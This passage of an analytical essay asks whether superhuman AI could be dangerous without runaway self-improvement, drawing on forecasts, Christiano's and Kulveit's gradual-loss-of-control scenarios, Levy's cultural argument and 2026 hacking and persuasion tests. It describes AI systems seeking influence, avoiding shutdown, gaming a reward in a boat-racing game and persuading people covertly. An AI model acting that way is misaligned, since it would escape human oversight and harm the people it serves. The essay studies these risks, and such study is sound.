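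His own forecasts were mostly too slow as well. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, and 97 percent in 2030. AI had reached 94 percent by September 2026. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters correctly predicted that AI wouldn't yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

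The largest error was about mathematics. Todd reports that in the latest large survey of AI researchers, in December 2024, more than 1,000 people estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their median estimate was about 2054. According to Todd, AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than that. In November, Levent Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, with Claude. Todd had put the chance of AI solving a famous open problem by the end of 2027 at 7 percent.

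Forecasters who specialised in AI also disagreed widely about this, which a median alone would not show. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts in a 2025 survey put the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040 at around 81 percent or higher, and another quarter put it at around 30 percent or lower.

Researchers haven't always been too cautious. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an earlier check of the milestones in the 2016 survey, found that they had predicted six too early and six too late, usually by only a little. They were too optimistic about some physical tasks. For example, they expected a robot to fold laundry as quickly as a shop assistant within six years, and none did. They were far too pessimistic about mathematics, where they expected machines to need about 43 years to prove publishable theorems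 routinely.

Todd's record covers a short period, and many of his examples are benchmarks on which progress was unusually fast. The errors are also closely related. He says he made most of his own because AI had begun to improve faster in 2024 and he had expected progress to fall about halfway between the old rate and the new one. If other forecasters assumed the same, many of their errors are one mistake repeated across different tests.

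That is a reason to think Walsh's experts put human-level AI too late, though it doesn't show by how much, since benchmarks measure only part of what a job requires. The 10 percent chance that researchers gave to a rapid takeoff is harder to judge. People who expect a trend to return to its old rate would be equally slow to recognise runaway growth and faster growth that came from spending more on computers. Nobody can check the forecast until two years after machines reach human level.

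## Whether superhuman AI could be dangerous without runaway growth

Many people worry about the singularity because they fear losing control of machines far more intelligent than themselves. In 2016, Walsh was guarded about whether an improbable runaway would make this danger improbable too. He thought superhuman machines might have less dramatic effects if they came without a singularity, but he still wanted planning to start straight away. He also expected even "quite limited AI" to have a large impact on war.

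The example of war counts against the idea that slower growth means milder effects. If limited AI can transform war, then the size of its effect depends more on what people use it for than on how intelligent it is. A weapon that finds and hits its own targets doesn't have to be good at anything else. Walsh's six arguments are about how machine intelligence will grow, and he gives no separate argument that slower growth would make it safer.

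### Four premises

The case for danger without a runaway needs four premises:

1. Machines will become better than people at some of the skills that give people control over their world, such as breaking into computers, persuading others or planning a war.
2. They can get there through ordinary improvement, with human engineers doing much of the work.
3. None of Walsh's six obstacles would stop them first.
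4. Machines with these skills might do great harm, either because someone uses them for it or because their own goals conflict with people's.

Walsh accepts the second premise, at least in outline, since he expects people to build superhuman machines. Chess is an example of how this can happen. Chess programs played like beginners in the 1950s. People spent the next four decades writing better programs and building faster computers, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. No program had redesigned itself, and progress continued after machines passed the best human player.

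Growth doesn't have to speed up for machines to surpass people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best human hacker scores 100, and that machines score 80 and gain four points a year. Machines match the best human after five years and are 40 points ahead after fifteen. If the yearly gains shrink, machines will take longer, but they will still pass people as long as the ceiling on their scores is above 100.

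The third premise therefore depends mainly on where the ceiling is. Most of Walsh's arguments are reasons to doubt that machines will improve themselves quickly, which doesn't matter if they can become dangerous slowly. A ceiling would limit them however they improved, but Walsh doesn't claim that people are already close to it. Even if it kept machines from getting far ahead of people overall, they might get far enough ahead in a few fields to be dangerous.

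### How much capability would be enough?

Yampolskiy ends his reply to Walsh by listing advantages that machines have over people. He offers them as reasons self-improvement might succeed, but most would be just as useful to a machine that never improved itself. A machine can know something about every discipline, pass a complex idea to another machine without putting it into words, and get more memory or processors when its owner buys them. It can also work without rest, and its owner can copy it.

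The last two advantages are enough to make a machine of ordinary ability very powerful. A program that works all 168 hours of the week does as much as just over four people with 40-hour jobs, even if it is no faster or cleverer than they are. Ten thousand copies would do the work of 42,000 people. A criminal gang or a small state that could never recruit that many skilled hackers might be able to rent the computers to run the copies.

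Some items on the list are doubtful. For example, Yampolskiy includes "near-optimal rationality" on the condition that the machine doesn't rely on heuristics, but practical AI systems rely on them for hard problems. The argument from copying doesn't depend on near-optimal rationality.

Sotala asks how capable AI could become and how much improvement that would take. He is answering critics who argue that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to be worth much. Small errors in a weather forecast grow over time, so forecasting further ahead takes rapidly increasing amounts of data and computing. The same may be true of forecasts about societies, in which case a very intelligent machine might predict events little better than people do.

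Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. The size of the birth canal, the energy a brain uses and the speed of nerve signals all constrain human intelligence, and none of these is related to how useful more intelligence would be. It would be a coincidence if the benefits ran out at the level our biology allows.

Sotala supports this with evidence that differences in ability continue to matter among the most able people. The evidence comes from a long-running American study of more than 5,000 exceptionally talented young people. Among participants in the most able 1 percent of the population, 3 percent of the top quarter got tenure at one of the 50 leading US universities, compared with 0.4 percent of the bottom quarter. Among a still more able group, about one person in 10,000, 19 percent had earned patents, compared with 7.5 percent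 of that top quarter and about 1 percent of the general population.

These figures suggest that the benefits of intelligence don't level off within the human range. They can't show what happens beyond it, and talented people may also have had better schools and more encouragement. In Sotala's evidence from forecasting, superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. Since they spent only a few hours a day on many questions, he thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors. A modest improvement in method may therefore let a forecaster predict much further ahead, though this evidence too extends only to the level of the best people.

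Sotala concludes that a machine could be superhuman even if its models of the world were roughly like people's. It couldn't plan world conquest completely in advance, because nobody could foresee every contingency. But an expert at a game can't plan every move from the start either, and still beats a novice by reacting better as the game goes on. A machine that adapted faster than its opponents could have a similar advantage.

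Sotala also suggests that a machine could learn some skills, such as mathematics and software security, without long experience in the outside world, because it can practise them on a computer and check its results. It could also learn a great deal about human behaviour from online conversations. Physics would probably need new experiments. He wrote this in 2017, and it now looks like a good guess about where machines would pull ahead.

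None of this establishes the fourth premise, that a capable machine would do harm. Everitt, Lea and Hutter's survey of safety research describes two ideas that support it. The first is Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, so a machine won't necessarily come to share human values as it becomes more intelligent. The second is that machines with many different goals would all have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire money, computers or influence, because these help with nearly any goal. Neither idea requires a sudden increase in intelligence, but both assume that the machine pursues goals over a long period, and neither shows how likely those goals are to be harmful.

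### The risks of a gradual takeoff

Some researchers think a gradual takeoff could bring its own dangers. In the 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described two ways people might lose control without any sudden event. In one, machines become very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as profits, reported crime or satisfaction with a product. These measures only stand in for what people want, and they become less reliable as machines get better at improving them. A police force that relied on such machines might reduce the number of crimes people report without making anyone safer.

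Christiano's other possibility is that training produces some systems that seek influence and behave well to get it. People then gradually give them more responsibility. In a crisis such as a war or a natural disaster, many of these systems might start to fail or misbehave together, and people might no longer be able to run essential services without them.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If machines could do all these jobs more cheaply, institutions would have less need to look after the people who used to do them. A government that got most of its revenue from taxing machines might pay less attention to its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do. Even if no machine rebelled, employers and officials could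 each make sensible decisions to use more AI that together left most people with little influence.

Both arguments describe how things could go wrong, but neither gives a reliable way to estimate the probability. They also depend on people doing nothing effective over many years. Voters could, for example, insist on keeping human officials or share out the income from machines. But a slower takeoff wouldn't remove the danger in either argument, because the harm comes from how much people rely on machines rather than how quickly the machines improve.

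### What slower growth gives people

The main benefit of slower growth is that people would have more time to learn from small accidents before machines could cause large ones. Suppose it takes two years to discover a dangerous flaw in a type of AI system, agree on a remedy and put it into use. If machine intelligence doubled every month, it would grow nearly 17 millionfold in that time, and the remedy would be for a kind of machine that no longer mattered. If it doubled every five years, it would grow by only about a third, and the remedy would probably still work.

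Slower growth would also give other people and machines time to catch up. In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016), a superintelligent AI first gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, Bostrom's term for an advantage large enough to achieve complete world domination, and then uses it to cause a catastrophe. Anything that makes such an advantage harder to gain therefore makes this kind of catastrophe less likely.

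*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper about competition between states, argues that if AI progress were gradual and the technology spread through the world as those of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state wouldn't necessarily gain a decisive military advantage, because others could keep up through their own development. For that, it would need an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability, large enough to undermine a nuclear power's threat to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise suggests that perhaps no single step in AI capability would give its owner a decisive advantage over everyone one step behind.

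This is a good reason to think that a runaway would be more dangerous than gradual progress, but a weaker reason to think that gradual progress is safe. If several states or companies have equally powerful machines, none may be able to dominate the others, but the machines could still have a large advantage over people. The machines might also share faults, since companies train them in similar ways and on much of the same data. Sotala mentions that more limited AI systems could help to detect and respond to a dangerous one, but this works only if those limited systems are reliable.

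An AI might also gain a decisive advantage without military force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a list of research questions about AI policy, raises the possibility that it could do so through "super-persuasion" instead of physical attacks, cyberattacks or economic power. A nuclear arsenal would not protect against an AI that had persuaded the people who control it.

Having time to correct a mistake doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Oil companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and doctors warned almost immediately that it would poison people. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. The harm was slow and the remedy was well known, but the companies that profited opposed the remedy and governments took decades to act. AI might be even harder to withdraw once hospitals, banks and armies depended on it. Still, people did eventually get rid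 of leaded petrol, which had no ability to seize control while they argued about it.

### Levy's case for worrying less

In *The Earthling's Secret Weapon* (Levy, 2016), the philosopher Neil Levy distinguishes two meanings of "singularity". The word can mean that machines become much more intelligent than people, or that people's fate comes to depend on machines, as the fate of gorillas now depends on people. Levy thinks we can reasonably expect the first this century, but that the second may take much longer. He suspects that machines could be more intelligent than people and still not outcompete them intellectually.

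His reason is that people owe their success less to intelligence than to *cumulative culture*, the knowledge and techniques that each generation learns from the last and improves a little. The opposite view is that clever individuals can solve whatever problems they meet. He calls this the "Martian model", after the story of an astronaut who uses science to survive alone on Mars.

Levy illustrates this with expeditions that went wrong. In 1846 two well-equipped British ships became stuck in the ice near King William Island in the Arctic, and everyone on board died, although the Netsilik Inuit considered the island rich in resources. About 50 years later the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen survived two winters there because the Netsilik taught him how. The Inuit survived because they had inherited methods for making warm clothes, hunting and building snow houses that no individual could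 have invented alone, not because they were more intelligent than British sailors.

In 1861 members of the Burke and Wills expedition across Australia tried to live on the seeds of a plant called nardoo. They had seen Aboriginal people grind the seeds and mix the powder with water, but hadn't learned to roast them first. The food filled their stomachs while depriving them of vitamin B, which probably hastened their deaths. They were intelligent enough to roast the seeds but didn't know they had to.

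Psychologists have also found that children rely heavily on copying. In a 1993 experiment, a demonstrator used a rake with its teeth pointing down to pull in sweets, many of which slipped through the gaps. Chimpanzees then flipped the rake over and used the flat side, which worked much better, while children tended to copy the demonstrator. Levy infers that people have usually done better by learning the local way of doing things than by working out a new one.

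He accepts that machines could have a culture too. They could learn from one another, divide up the work and perhaps design better ways of accumulating knowledge than people have. But he thinks they would then have a reason to keep people around, because groups reason better when their members disagree. Scientists tend to look for evidence for their own theories, and their rivals look for evidence against them, so the group finds errors that each member would miss. A group whose members all think alike can become more extreme in its existing views. Machines would therefore benefit from human ideas, and might find it more efficient to use the diversity that already exists than to simulate it. People would benefit from the machines' discoveries in return, and might not fall far behind.

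The first half of Levy's argument is a useful warning against treating intelligence as magic, but it applies less well to the AI systems that companies have since built. These systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which includes much of our cumulative culture, so they are unlike a brilliant stranger who arrives in the Arctic with no local knowledge. Levy anticipated this possibility and replied that access to the culture of one moment wouldn't be enough in a changing world. However, companies now replace their models several times a year, and the models can look up new information.

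Levy's account of human success also supports the case that AI could be dangerous without runaway growth, although he doesn't use it that way. People took control of most of the planet, and of the fate of gorillas, by building up knowledge, tools and organisations over thousands of years, while their individual intelligence hardly changed. If culture is the source of power, machines that share what they learn with millions of copies might become very powerful without becoming more intelligent.

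The second half is less convincing. It assumes that the machines' goals include learning things that human disagreement would help them discover. Even then, they might need only a few thousand people, or might get enough diversity by training machines in different ways. People benefit from a variety of wild plants and animals, but that hasn't been a strong enough reason to keep them from driving many species to extinction while pursuing other goals.

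Levy acknowledges these weaknesses. He says his points don't amount to "anything like a decisive argument", and that machines might simulate diversity or develop their culture in ways that harm people. He claims only that the future may not be bleak even if superintelligence comes soon, which is compatible with a serious risk.

### Two tests from 2026

Two results from 2026 let us compare these arguments with what AI systems can do. The first is about breaking into computer networks. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, described giving two OpenAI models its hardest simulated company network. Both broke into it without human help in every attempt they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to get through the institute's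 small, weakly defended test network only in April.

The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than intended. A real company might notice the intruder and shut it out. But the result fits the first premise. A model doesn't have to be better than people at everything to be dangerous, and GPT-6.2 Astra still misinterprets simple pictures that most people would understand.

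The change was also abrupt, which might look like evidence of runaway growth. It needn't be. Suppose an attack takes 50 steps and fails if any one of them goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time will complete the attack about once in 200 attempts. At 99 percent per step it will succeed about 60 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 95 percent of the time. Steady improvement in the single steps can therefore take a model from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding. (Real models can often retry a failed step, so the calculation is only an illustration.)

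This weakens the argument that slower growth gives people time to react. If dangerous abilities depend on long chains of steps, people may get little warning even when the underlying progress is smooth. Testers can partly address this by measuring how far a model gets through the steps instead of only whether it finishes.

The second result comes from *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), in which AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Vinge imagined his prisoners using the same skill on their captors. Sotala's suggestion that machines could learn about people from recorded conversations now looks well founded.

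An AI that persuades better than a canvasser is still far from super-persuasion. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert influence in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. A chatbot quietly argued against its users' opinion on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks it had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, whereas a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The 21-point effect is substantial, but people who know that a machine is trying to persuade them can stop talking to it.

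Both results are evidence that machines could outdo experts at some dangerous tasks without runaway growth. They also count against the first half of Levy's argument, where he doubted that greater intelligence would give machines much power over people, because these machines combine their intelligence with what they learned from human culture. The results don't show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, because a simulated network has no defenders who learn from the last attack, and a charity donation is a much smaller request than control of a weapon.

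Neither result can show whether a runaway will happen. A model may become a better hacker because its developer used more computing power, because human researchers found a better training method, or because earlier models helped to build it. A runaway would need this last kind of feedback, and AI already does much of the programming at leading companies. But any of the three could produce the same test score. To tell them apart, someone would have to measure how much slower progress would have been without the models' help, and whether that help makes each round of improvement proportionately larger or faster than the one before.

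### Walsh's later books

Walsh has written more about the dangers of AI since 2016. In *2062* (2018), he sharpened his case against a runaway and added the argument that a tipping point is unlikely to lie below human intelligence. But much of the book is about changes to areas such as work, war, privacy and politics that don't depend on a singularity. *The Shortest History of AI* (2025) is mainly about the ideas behind the technology. *God AI* (2026) deals directly with whether superintelligent machines could end human life.

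Bill Browne, who runs a programme on democracy at an Australian think tank, reviewed *God AI* for The Point. According to Browne, Walsh discusses several reasons why human-level and superhuman AI might be out of reach, but expects smarter-than-human AI to arrive, probably within this lifetime. Walsh takes seriously the risk that it could cause human extinction, but also expects benefits, including cures for diseases and freedom from having to work.

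One danger in the book is what Walsh calls the King Midas problem. In the Greek myth, Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and then found that this included his food. *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (Walsh and Osborne, 2026), an excerpt published by Live Science, describes how an advanced AI might do what someone asked for with disastrous results, because the instruction was badly thought out and omitted something the person cared about.

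Simple systems already have this problem. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would have to finish the race to score well. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players. Greater ability, however the machine acquired it, would make a mistake like this more harmful, since a more capable machine can find more ways to satisfy a careless instruction and has more power to carry them out.

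Browne considers the chapter on existential threats the weakest in the book. Walsh concentrates on things that could kill everyone, such as theoretical cobalt bombs and "mirror life". He himself concludes that the lessons of past extinctions are "disappointingly modest". Browne would have preferred more about wars, famines and diseases that could kill millions or billions of people without ending the species. He finds the later chapters, which describe harm that AI is already doing, stronger. A machine doesn't have to be as intelligent as a person to drop a bomb on a school or report an activist to the secret police. Walsh made the same point about war in his 2016 paper.

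It is less clear whether Walsh still doubts a runaway. Browne reports that Walsh recognises the arguments against superintelligence ever arriving, but doesn't mention self-improvement or how fast Walsh expects machines to advance. The King Midas problem doesn't settle the question, because it could arise with or without a runaway. Someone could take the risk of extinction seriously and still think, as Walsh did in 2016, that machines will become superhuman gradually.

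In an August 2026 interview, published in German by the Walsroder Zeitung as *KI-Experte Toby Walsh*, Walsh was enthusiastic about AI's usefulness for research. He uses it to digest the scientific literature and to help with proofs. He compared scientists who don't use it to an astronomer who refuses to use the largest telescope, and believes they won't be able to compete because others will work much faster and reach deeper insights. If AI speeds up research in general, it presumably speeds up AI research too, which is part of what a runaway would require. But a telescope can't design a better telescope, so the comparison suggests that he still sees AI as a tool for scientists. These remarks aren't enough to conclude that he has changed his mind about a runaway or is denying it again.

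*God AI* contains an analogy that isn't among the six arguments. Bees are intelligent in their way, but nobody imagines that they could create something more intelligent than a bee, so why should people be able to create something more intelligent than a person? The analogy illustrates a point from the 2016 paper, where Walsh wrote that people may or may not be intelligent enough to design such a machine. It is a reason to doubt the first step but has little bearing on what would follow. It is also a poor comparison, because bees don't design anything deliberately or pass on written plans for the next generation to improve, and people have already built machines that beat them at chess.

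Walsh also suggests in the book that corporations are superintelligent entities that people have already created. Apple, for example, can make an iPhone, which no one person could make from scratch. He uses this to argue that AI enthusiasts overrate intelligence and think too little about power. A corporation with enough money and influence can do great harm without genius-level intelligence, so the example supports the view that AI could be dangerous without runaway growth.

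The comparison with corporations could also support Walsh's older doubts about runaway growth, although Browne doesn't report him using it that way. Corporations have spent centuries trying to become more effective, some of them by paying other companies for advice, and the results have been impressive but not explosive. The world economy has recently grown by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. Perhaps superintelligent machines would improve themselves at a similarly moderate pace. But a corporation that wants to double its workforce has to find and train existing people, whereas the owner of a capable AI system needs only more computers to run more copies of it.
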